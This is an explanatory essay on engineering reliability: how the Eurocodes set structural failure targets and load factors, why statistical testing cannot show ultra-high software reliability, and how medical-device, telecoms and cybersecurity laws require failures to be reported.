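The first generation of Eurocodes recommends minimum values of β that depend on the consequences of failure. The values below come from BSI's edition of *EN 1990:2002*, the standard that sets the basis for the other Eurocodes. The last column converts each β to a probability.

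| Typical structure | Minimum β over 50 years | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Farm storage building | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Home or office building | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Grandstand or concert hall | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |

Few designers calculate β. They check that a deliberately high load, the design load, is smaller than a deliberately low resistance, the design resistance. EN 1990 offers a simple way to set both from a target β: put the design load 0.7β standard deviations above its mean and the design resistance 0.8β standard deviations below its mean. For the rod and a target of 3.8:

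- Design load = 300 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 30 = 380 kN
- Design resistance = 500 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 40 = 378 kN

The rod narrowly fails the check, although its true β of 4.0 is above the target. The fixed values 0.7 and 0.8 are approximations that suit many combinations of load and resistance, and here they are slightly conservative.

The code then replaces these statistics with factors. Engineers commonly quote the strength that 95 percent of parts exceed, which is 434 kN for this rod. Dividing 434 by 378 gives a resistance factor of about 1.15. If the code's standard load is 300 kN, dividing 380 by 300 gives a load factor of about 1.27. A designer multiplies the load by the load factor, divides the strength by the resistance factor and compares the results. The Eurocodes recommend load factors of 1.35 for permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, and 1.50 for variable loads, such as snow, wind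 and people.

A single pair of load factors can't give every structure the same β. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 design situations covering steel, concrete, timber and other materials. With the usual formula for combining loads, the weighted average was 3.74, close to the target, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about one failure in 120 to one in 300,000. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages generally above the target, but values vary widely and a non-negligible share of designs fall below it. Both studies found wide variation between designs, although their averages differ, evidently because the researchers made different assumptions.

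Choosing factors to reduce this unevenness is called calibration. Köhler and colleagues searched for the load factors that minimised:

sum over all situations of: weight × (β − target β)²

The weights reflect how common each situation is. The best factors were 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. They roughly halved the scatter in β.

The committee revising the Eurocodes kept the factors 1.35 and 1.50. Formichi (2025), who chairs the group responsible for EN 1990, gave the reasons in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, quoting the European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024). The theory behind the new factors was open to question, so large a change could have large economic consequences, and the record of existing structures showed no urgent need for it. The decision was probably reasonable,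 but the calculation had clearly not settled the matter, and the committee relied partly on the fact that structures built with the old factors had mostly stayed up.

### What the calculation leaves out

EN 1990 describes its failure probabilities as "only notional values" that need not match actual failure rates. These values let engineers compare designs and adjust factors consistently. They leave out gross human error, such as forgetting a load, misreading a drawing or omitting half the bolts. *Target Reliability*, by the international specialists of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, likewise applies its targets to structures as designed, not as built.

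The omission can easily outweigh everything in the calculation. Suppose one rod in a thousand leaves the workshop with half its intended strength. Such a rod would have a mean resistance of 250 kN against a mean load of 300 kN, and would very probably fail. The overall probability of failure would be about one in a thousand, some 30 times the calculated figure. Raising the load factor a little would hardly change this. In software terminology, the reliability index covers random failures but not systematic ones, such as those caused by a designer's mistake.

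Studies of structural failures suggest that errors are the main cause. In 1976 Matousek and Schneider, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, published a study of 800 structural failures, in which 504 people died. They attributed 36 percent of the cases where engineers were at fault to insufficient knowledge, 16 percent to underestimating some influence on the structure, 14 percent to ignorance, carelessness or negligence, and 13 percent to forgetfulness or mistakes. Only 7 percent involved a situation that nobody could have known about. They judged that careful reading by the next person in the process would have caught about a third of the errors, and that extra checks could have caught roughly another half.

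*Analysis of Structural Failures* also found that human error was the main cause of failure in 23 major accidents, though its scores were subjective. In 2007, Frühwald and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden examined 127 failures of timber structures and traced about half to design and about a quarter to work on site. Wood quality and production together accounted for only about 11 percent, although timber's variable strength is one of the main uncertainties in the calculations. A later review of Irish failures attributed about 60 percent of cases to contractors and about 40 percent to designers, and found that existing structural theory could explain every failure.

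These shares are less exact than they look, because investigators can trace almost any collapse to a decision that someone should have made differently, and "insufficient knowledge" could describe a negligent engineer or a reasonable one. The studies also start from failures, so they don't show how often people make the same errors without consequences. But they cover different countries, materials and decades, and none suggests that unlucky combinations of load and strength cause most failures.

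The codes deal with gross error mainly through checking. EN 1990 suggests that designers may check their own work on minor structures, that a colleague should check ordinary ones, and that a separate organisation should check those whose failure would do the most harm. The formula for β has no term for any of these checks.

### Comparing the targets with real collapses

A β of 3.8 implies about 0.7 failures among 10,000 similar structures in 50 years. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true failure probability was no higher, engineers would have to observe about 41,000 such structures for 50 years without a failure. By then, owners would have altered many of the structures, and the code would have changed several times.

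European countries have unintentionally run a weaker test. The Eurocodes let each country choose among three formulas for combining loads, and Köhler and colleagues found that these gave average values of β of 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48. If these values matched real failure rates, structures designed with the lowest-scoring formula would fail nearly three times as often as those designed with the highest. After about 20 years, Köhler and colleagues knew of no reports that any of the formulas had led to higher failure rates. But collapses are so rare, and so many are due to error, that even a threefold difference might go unnoticed.

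Researchers can learn more by pooling data on many kinds of structure. Proske (2019) compared published collapse frequencies for bridges with calculated failure probabilities and found that they agreed well. *Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) found that calculated probabilities were on average higher than observed collapse frequencies, which varied considerably between countries.

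If human error causes most collapses and the calculations ignore it, real collapses should be more common than predicted, so this agreement is surprising. One likely explanation is that the two figures measure different events. The calculation usually concerns a single beam or column reaching its limit, whereas Proske and Schmid count a collapse when a chain of such failures destroys the building beyond repair. Other parts of a building can often take over the load from a failed beam, and designers' models tend to underestimate strength. Some collapses also go unreported. These effects could roughly offset the omission of human error, so the agreement is reassuring about the safety of structures but only weakly supports the calculations.

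### Margins inherited from older practice

EN 1990 states that most of its factors are based mainly on a long tradition of building rather than on statistical analysis. Taras (2021) traces this history for steel. Around 1950, designers limited stress to the steel's yield strength, at which it begins to deform permanently, divided by about 1.7. By about 1990 they were using separate factors of 1.5 for load and 1.1 for material, which multiply to 1.65, almost the same margin. Taras describes about 70 years of experience with essentially the same notional level of safety for ordinary grades of steel.

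This caution is reasonable. Old margins have worked in millions of structures, including many with errors in them, and a committee that cut them to match a calculation might remove the reserve that protected people from those errors. But a record of few collapses can't show whether a margin is just large enough or twice as large as it needs to be. Köhler and colleagues argue that the current factors waste material in some designs, which adds to cost and environmental damage. Experience is also a poor guide to new materials and forms of construction, as the failures of the Comet airliner showed.

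The target is partly a matter of choice. JCSS derived its targets by weighing the cost of extra safety against the cost of failure, and it recommends a β of 4.2 over one year for the most common design situation. The equivalent Eurocode target for ordinary buildings is 4.7, which implies a probability of failure about ten times lower. National authorities may set their own targets, and specialists were still debating the right levels in 2025 (Formichi, Landi and Croce, *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*).

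Physical engineering's strongest evidence is therefore its measurements of materials and loads, which anyone with the right equipment can repeat. The failure record prompted many of those measurements, showed the importance of human error, and gives committees some confidence that existing margins are adequate. But the record is too sparse to confirm a failure probability of one in 14,000. The exact margins, including the factors of 1.35 and 1.50, come mostly from inherited judgement, which engineers later expressed in terms of probability.

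## What can be measured about software failure

To learn how long an axle will last, an engineer can break bars cut from the same steel. Software has no material to test like this. The direct way to measure how often a program fails is to run it, or watch other people run it, and count the failures per hour of use. What this count can show depends on how software differs from physical parts and on how rare the failures are.

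### Why a passed test shows less

All software failures are systematic, and a program given the same input in the same state normally does the same thing every time. This does not necessarily make software easier to study than steel, because the next input may be one that nobody has tried.

A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) explains that most physical devices behave continuously, so a test result also covers similar conditions, and testers can save time by making the test harsher. Software testers usually can't rely on either advantage. A program can handle one input correctly and fail on another that is almost identical, according to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*. For example, if a program counts its own runs with a counter that can't go above 65,535, and it mishandles the counter's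 return to zero, it will work 65,535 times and fail on the next run.

A program's failure rate also depends on how people use it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. When an axle's use changes, engineers can measure the new loads and read its expected life off a fatigue curve, but Littlewood knew of no way to test a program under one pattern of use and calculate its reliability under another. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996 after its designers reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, which flew a different path.

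Failure data from one version of a program may not apply to the next. A phone app may change every two weeks, whereas a grade of steel can stay the same for decades. Most changes are probably harmless, but a bad one can introduce a fault worse than any it removes. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood therefore recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the time it has run without failure since then.

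Running a thousand copies of a program provides more information than running one only if the copies encounter different conditions, because they all share the same faults. Testing a thousand axles, by contrast, shows how widely their lifespans differ, because the axles themselves vary slightly.

### The zero-failure bound

Even a program that has never failed provides some evidence about its failure rate. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, with each failure independent of the others. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is:

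P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

Choose a small probability α, such as 0.01. If λ were −ln(α)/T or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most α. So after T failure-free hours, one can say with confidence 1 − α that:

λ < −ln(α) / T

Showing with 99 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, because −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. A single copy would have to run for 525,000 years. At 95 percent confidence, the test takes 3 billion hours. The standard IEC 61508 includes a table with the same two figures. Here, 99 percent confidence means that a program that missed the target would fail during at least 99 percent of such tests, not that the program has a 99 percent chance of meeting the target.

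Some systems act only when something calls on them, such as the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. For these, engineers count demands instead of hours. If each demand has a probability p of failure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α gives:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

To be 99 percent confident that a program's probability of failure per test is below 0.001, testers need about 4,600 tests without a failure. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* rounds this up to 5,000 and adds that if testing reveals ten bugs, the program needs nearer to 20,000 further tests without a failure. Finding bugs is evidence that the program has more of them, although programmers often feel more confident afterward.

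The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a shutdown system with about 100,000 lines of code. Its designers originally wanted no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, which would take about 46,000 failure-free tests to show. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of that size after the regulator had licensed the system. The tests before licensing did not represent real emergencies closely enough to support the original target, and assessors accepted only a weaker claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. A review of the whole plant, which also has a simpler hard-wired shutdown system, found this sufficient.

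### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Aviation standards require that an aircraft function fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, cites about one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 hours as the lowest rate that testing can practically demonstrate, which is at least 10,000 times the rate the standards allow.

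In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered software with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and they thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

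Reliability growth models track how a program improves as programmers remove bugs, then project the trend forward. In an experiment with six programs, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six successive versions. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The shortest time for any of the six programs was 45,000 years.

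Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that the majority produce. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs in the 1980s, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood's explanation is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes and some inputs are difficult for everyone. Taking the majority output still helped, but measuring how much it helps in a particular system would require the same impossibly long test.

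Littlewood and Strigini, specialists in software reliability at City University in London, reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. If every failure rate seems equally likely before testing, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of doing so for a second year, unless there is other evidence that the program is good.

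These arguments limit how much reliability anyone can show before release, but software can be more reliable than that. To illustrate this, Bishop calculates that if each airliner had 100 critical systems that each failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, the world's jets would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents from all causes was about 40. One participant in the mailing-list discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* inferred from Boeing's accident statistics that critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had achieved a rate of about one failure in 100 million hours. It took hundreds of millions of hours in service to show this.

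Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but take little time to test on each one. Testers can compress years of such a system's use into a much shorter test. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, reaching their target would take a little over a year of testing. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't compress its use this way.

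### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

Even when a program fails often enough to study, its faults differ enormously in how many failures they cause. The best-known evidence comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine IBM software products. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), Adams analysed design errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. Unlike most collections of software faults, the study includes a measure of exposure. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) explains that IBM charged customers for machine use and so knew how much they ran their machines.

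Adams estimated how long one copy of a product would run, on average, before each fault caused a problem, and sorted the faults into eight classes. Littlewood reprints the results, and the table below gives them for one product. The last column combines the first two columns to estimate each class's share of failures.

| Average running time before the fault causes a problem | Share of faults | Share of failures |
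|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Nearly two-thirds of the faults would each cause a problem less than once in 1,500 years on a single machine. Fewer than 2 percent of the faults caused about two-thirds of the failures, and the rarest third caused less than 1 percent. The other eight products had similar distributions of faults. Ladkin confused faults with failures in concluding from the rarest third of the faults that testing could leave a third of failures undiscovered.

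The same imbalance explains why debugging becomes less productive over time. The most active faults tend to cause failures first, so programmers remove them early. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood describes, the average time between failures rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. That is less than a fourfold improvement, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

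Adams concluded that customers gained most from fixes for a small number of active faults, which cause frequent failures and are found early in a product's life. Once a product had been used for hundreds of months, the typical customer did better to fix most faults only after they caused trouble, partly because fixes can introduce new faults. A fault in the most active class causes about 3,000 times as many failures as one in the rarest class. If more than about one in 3,000 fixes introduced a fault of the most active class, installing fixes for the rarest class would cause more failures than it prevented.

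A manufacturer may still have reason to fix rare faults. A fault that surfaces once in 5,000 years on one machine would cause about 200 failures a year across a million machines. Adams measured how often faults caused problems, not how much harm they did, and a fault that could kill someone may be worth fixing however rare it is. A rare fault can also be a security risk, because an attacker can look for the input that triggers it and supply it on purpose. Adams's figures come from large computers of the 1970s, and modern products may have a different mix of common and rare faults.

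Companies often measure software quality by defects per thousand lines of code, but Adams's results also make this measure less useful. Ladkin reports that one careful developer, Praxis, achieved 0.22 in a system for landing helicopters on ships and 0.04 in a smart-card system. These figures are very low, but they do not give a failure rate. A program with ten faults from the class that causes failures least often would fail far less often than a program with one fault from the class that causes them most often.

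### Whether software has a failure rate

The calculations so far assume that a program has a failure rate, which some engineers deny. In an email exchange with Littlewood, Tudor (2015) accepted that the conditions a program runs under are probably random, but argued that the program itself is not random and so has no "reliability".

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, developed this objection. Many statistical models treat the runs of a program as a Bernoulli process, like tosses of a coin, with the same chance of failure every time. The program with the faulty counter does not fit this model, because its chance of failure is zero for 65,535 runs and then jumps to one. A program that mishandles 29 February does not fit it either. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and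 Tudor also doubt that a million copies running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, since the short runs could not reveal a fault that appears only after two hours.

They accept that the model may suit a simple safety interlock that stores no data between runs. For most software, they prefer formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification, supplemented by testing. Existing standards differ. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence for software, whereas DO-178C, the 2011 successor to the avionics standard DO-178B, does not let developers derive a failure rate from the level of checking they have done.

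Two replies appeared later that year. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the leap-day example a textbook mistake, because tests of date-dependent software have to include every kind of date the software will process. They agreed that coin-toss models don't fit every program, but noted that more general models exist. They also defended the coin-toss model for reactor protection systems, because demands on these systems may come a year apart, so one demand is unlikely to affect the next.

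According to Ladkin's *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022), a valid test requires the tester to define where each trial starts and ends, return the program to the same starting state, and prevent earlier trials from affecting later ones. The faulty counter breaks these conditions because it carries a number from one run to the next. Ladkin nevertheless agreed with Daniels and Tudor that engineers can't look up a number of hours in the IEC 61508 table and assume it applies to their program.

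In the leap-day example, the zero-failure bound holds for a single copy of the program. At 99 percent confidence, 35,040 failure-free hours show only that a program fails less than once in about 7,600 hours. A program that fails every leap day fails about once in 35,000 hours, so the bound is correct as a long-run average. It becomes seriously wrong when the hours from many copies are added together. A thousand copies running through the same four years would accumulate 35 million hours, and the formula would put the rate below one failure in 7.6 million hours. That limit is too low by a factor of more than 200, because all the copies went through the same dates.

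Tudor is right that a program has no failure rate independent of how people use it, but this proves little because the same is true of an axle. The argument for statistical methods is stronger than the argument against them where engineers know the conditions well and can restart the program between trials. Daniels and Tudor's criticism is strongest against justifying the use of ready-made software in safety-critical systems by its many hours of operation elsewhere, a practice they say parts of industry want regulators to accept.

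They argue instead that nearly 30 years of service show that DO-178B and its successor are sufficient, since no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to these standards failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini replied that this is itself a statistical argument, and a loose one. The argument also leaves out wrong requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the software did what its requirements specified, and those requirements were dangerous. A useful record of software failures would have to include such cases.

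### What software records better than steel

Software is easier to study than steel in some ways. A computer can log its inputs and the exact time of each event, and engineers can often replay a failure as many times as they like, which they can't do with a broken spar. A version number can identify exactly which program was running, whereas two bars of the same grade of steel always differ a little. Products connected to the internet can also report their running time and crashes, so a manufacturer can collect both from millions of copies.

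These advantages have limits. Littlewood notes that engineers often struggle to reproduce a failure because it depended on something hard to observe, such as what other programs were doing on the same computer. Automatic reports also work better for crashes than for wrong answers. A program that calculates the wrong dose may keep running normally, and no failure will be logged unless someone or something checks the result.

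The greatest advantage may be that one failure can lead to a repair in every copy. Bishop calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a fleet has N dangerous faults. After each failure there is a probability p_fix that engineers diagnose the fault and repair it correctly, and the whole fleet stops while they try. Then:

expected failures over the fleet's life ≤ N / p_fix

In Bishop's aviation example, N is 1 and p_fix is 0.1, so the fault causes an average of ten failures before engineers remove it. If one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, the fleet can expect 0.01 accidents over its lifetime. If the aircraft keep flying and each attempted repair takes three months, the expected number rises to 0.021. That is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours over five years of sales, compared with 100 per billion if nobody fixed the fault.

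By the same formula, if better failure records raised p_fix from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected number of failures would fall from ten to two. But the model assumes that fixes introduce no new faults and that engineers can estimate how many dangerous faults remain. It also averages the risk over the fleet's whole life, so early passengers could face much more danger than later ones. Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept this kind of argument.

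### Which systems can have a usable record

For a program that runs continuously, the number of copies in use largely determines how rare a failure its record can rule out. The table applies the zero-failure bound at 99 percent confidence, assuming that the copies run the same version for 192 days under a representative range of conditions.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Copies running continuously |
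|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 46,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 460,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 4.6 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 460 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 4.6 billion | 1 million |

Widely used software, such as phone operating systems and web browsers, can therefore provide very good data on crashes after release. Frequent updates reduce the data available for each version. If the manufacturer releases a new version every two weeks and counts each one separately, data from a million copies can rule out only failure rates above one in 73 million hours. That limit is still far stricter than most users need. Ordinary crashes are also common enough to count directly. If failures are independent, about 100 of them are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 percent, which would often be enough to compare two versions.

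Systems that act only on rare demands can build a useful test record before release, as at Sizewell B, if the target is around one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands and the tests resemble real emergencies. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that standards are unlikely to require such measurement because it is practical for only some software. Developers who do only what a standard requires may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

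Aircraft software falls between these cases. Bishop estimates that the world's civil jets fly about 50 million hours a year. Even if every jet ran one copy of the same unchanged program, it would take about 92 years without a failure to confirm a failure rate of one per billion hours, and about nine years to confirm one per 100 million hours. Regulators have to decide whether to approve a new aircraft long before either rate could be confirmed.

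Failure counts can't support even a modest reliability claim about specialised systems with few copies. If twenty air-traffic centres ran the same voice system for a year without a failure, engineers could conclude only that it fails less than about once in four years at each centre. They are likely to learn more about such systems by investigating each failure than by counting failures.

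## Reporting software failures

A software failure can be counted or investigated only if someone reports it, and for most software no law requires this. In Britain after 1882, the owner of a boiler that exploded had 24 hours to notify the government. A company whose scheduling program halts a customer's factory for a day usually has no duty to tell anyone except, in some cases, the customer. Existing reporting duties cover particular industries, such as medical devices, telecoms and banking, or particular causes, mainly cyberattacks.

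### Why firms keep failures to themselves

According to the National Research Council committee, some software producers may hide evidence that could damage their product's image. Others reasonably fear giving proprietary information to competitors, or have nothing to gain from paying to organise and distribute failure data. Many developers have never seriously considered using their records to judge how dependable their product is, so they aren't withholding anything. The committee did not measure how common each reason is.

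It also noted that software developers commonly disclaim liability for defects to a greater extent than customers expect from manufacturers in other industries. The effect on reporting is unclear, because a firm that owes its customers nothing after a failure has less reason to study it but also less to lose by admitting it.

Fear of helping attackers has reduced what the public can see about failures. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, used to make telephone companies' outage reports public. In 2004 it extended the reporting duty to mobile and other networks and made the reports confidential, after the Department of Homeland Security warned that terrorists could use them to find weak points in networks.

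Quick repair may also keep many software failures private, though this explanation is more conjectural. Restarting a program often restores service within minutes and can erase the memory contents that would have explained the failure, whereas an exploded boiler left wreckage that the whole neighbourhood could see. However, firms often keep logs that would allow them to report a software failure later.

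The lack of inspection by insurers may also matter. Unlike boiler insurers, companies that insure against cyberattacks rely mostly on questionnaires and scans of a customer's internet-facing systems, and they rarely examine a program's code. They hold records of claims but generally don't share them. Closer inspection might produce a better public record, but this is only a guess, since some British boiler inspectors also withheld details.

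### The duties in late 2026

Four of the six main reporting duties come from recent cybersecurity or resilience laws. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, and its NIS2 directive covers essential services such as energy, transport, health and, since October 2024, telecoms. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products that contain software. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will cover many operators of essential services once its final rule takes effect.

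| Duty | What triggers a report | Main deadlines | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Individual reports naming the device and manufacturer |
| US telecoms | An outage of at least 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, among other triggers | For most providers, 2 hours, 3 days and 30 days | FCC | Official reports on a few major outages |
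| DORA | An incident that passes set thresholds for its effect on important services | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major and 24 hours after it becomes aware; then 72 hours; then one month | National financial regulator | Anonymous yearly totals |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause serious disruption, loss or harm | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | National cybersecurity team or regulator | Anonymous totals |
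| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours and 72 hours; then 14 days after a fix for vulnerabilities, or one month for incidents | National cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Some vulnerabilities after a fix; trend reports later |
| CIRCIA (pending) | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for incidents; 24 hours for payments | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Anonymous summaries, once the rule takes effect |

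These duties differ more in what triggers a report than in what the report must contain. Most require a short early notice, when the firm may know little, and a later account of the cause and the remedy. The FDA's form also identifies the device and includes the manufacturer's evaluation of it. On CISA's newest form, which firms outside the federal government can use voluntarily, the firm states whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. These categories are more useful for tracking attackers than for describing a fault that caused trouble without an attack.

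NIS2 is in force, but member states have passed the necessary national laws at different times, and the European Commission proposed amendments in January 2026, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026). The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty starts on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the Act's technical requirements for products, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that the duty also covers products already on the market. Manufacturers report through a single online platform run by ENISA, and the European Commission has set out when national teams may withhold a notification from one another. A full year of figures will not exist until September 2027.

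Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but the final rule has been delayed repeatedly. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline. The government's next target was May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025), but CISA was still holding public meetings on the proposal in June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

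Companies objected that CISA's proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents covered too many firms, would send CISA too many reports of minor incidents and would collect sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. They also complained that it overlapped with other rules. Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* cites a 2023 federal review of 52 existing or proposed US requirements for reporting cyber incidents. The overlap burdens companies, but all 52 requirements concern cybersecurity, so a firm could face several of them after an attack and none after an equally damaging bug.

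In July 2024, for example, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had attacked them, so a similar event would probably not count as a cyber incident under CIRCIA. DORA covers accidents as well as attacks, so banks would have to report any major disruption from such an event.

### Medical device reports and recalls

Medical devices have the most open record, but few failures were reported at first. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a study of more than 1,000 device failures. According to the National Research Council committee's summary, 9 percent of the failures had caused an injury, 37 percent could have caused death or serious injury, and only 1 percent had been reported to the FDA. The FDA therefore learned of at most about one in nine of the failures that caused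 an injury.

Manufacturers already had to report failures at the time, but they could report only those they knew about. In 1990 Congress extended the duty to hospitals, which now report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year. This total doesn't show whether devices have become more dangerous, because there are many more devices than in 1986 and more people have to report. Each report also records only a suspicion that a device caused harm, which may turn out to be wrong.

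Recall records contain more information about software faults, because the manufacturer has to explain what it is correcting. A software recall often means installing an update rather than returning the device. In an FDA study of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, software faults caused 242, or 7.7 percent. Programmers had introduced 192 of those 242 faults while changing the software after its first release.

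This supports Edward Adams's concern that fixes can introduce new faults, but it doesn't give the risk of any single change, because the study counted the changes that led to recalls but not those that caused no trouble. The risk would have been one in ten if manufacturers had made 1,920 changes in total, or one in 1,000 if they had made 192,000.

Later studies found a larger role for software. In *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (2013), Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues examined 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011. They attributed about 23 percent to failures of computer-based parts, and nearly two-thirds of those to software. Software therefore accounted for about 15 percent of all recalls, roughly twice its share in the 1990s. The increase does not show that medical software became less reliable, because devices contained far more software by then and the two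 studies classified recalls differently. Jay Ronquillo and Diana Zuckerman (2017) counted recalls of 627 software devices from 2011 to 2015, covering 1.4 million units. Twelve of those devices had recalls in the FDA's most serious class.

Counting devices gives a different result from counting recalls. Between 1990 and 2000, recalls for faults in built-in software affected more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which according to the National Research Council committee was 41 percent of all such devices recalled. A software fault affects every patient whose device runs that version, while a batch of badly welded cases might affect a few thousand.

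Even this open system had a large gap for about two decades. The FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports, and it left these summaries out of its public database. After Kaiser Health News described the practice in 2019, the FDA ended the programme and released more than five million records. Until then, a surgeon searching the database for problems with a surgical stapler could have seen only a small fraction of those the FDA knew about.

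### What telecoms outages reveal about software

Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the FCC's then public reports to analyse major telephone network outages from 1992 to 1994. Software errors caused 14 percent of the outages but only 2 percent of the customer time lost. Since the FCC made the reports confidential, outsiders have not been able to repeat this analysis with newer American data. The FCC still publishes its findings on some very large outages, such as the one in February 2024, when an error during a routine network change at AT&T blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to the emergency number 911.

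Europe publishes less about individual outages but more about their causes. Operators report major outages to national regulators, who send summaries to ENISA. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) analyses 188 incidents in 26 EU countries and two neighbouring ones. It measures harm in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the hours the outage lasted. Its two software categories are software bugs and faulty changes or updates.

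| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 156 | 188 |
| All user hours lost | 3,906 million | 1,743 million |
| Incidents involving faulty software changes | about 23 | 29 |
| User hours lost in those incidents | 2,731 million | 524 million |
| Incidents involving software bugs | 16 | 23 |
| User hours lost in those incidents | 222 million | 142 million |

Together the two categories accounted for up to 28 percent of incidents and 38 percent of lost user hours in 2024, and up to 25 percent of incidents and 76 percent of lost hours in 2023. These are upper limits because an incident with several causes may be counted in both categories. The summary of the 2024 report gives a slightly lower figure for faulty changes, 515 million hours.

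Software's share of incidents stayed fairly steady while its share of the harm halved. A few very large outages can cause such a swing. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that the fall in total hours may reflect better management and more resilient networks. This is possible, but two years of such uneven data provide little support for it. Many countries have also lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, which raises the number of reported incidents even if networks fail no more often.

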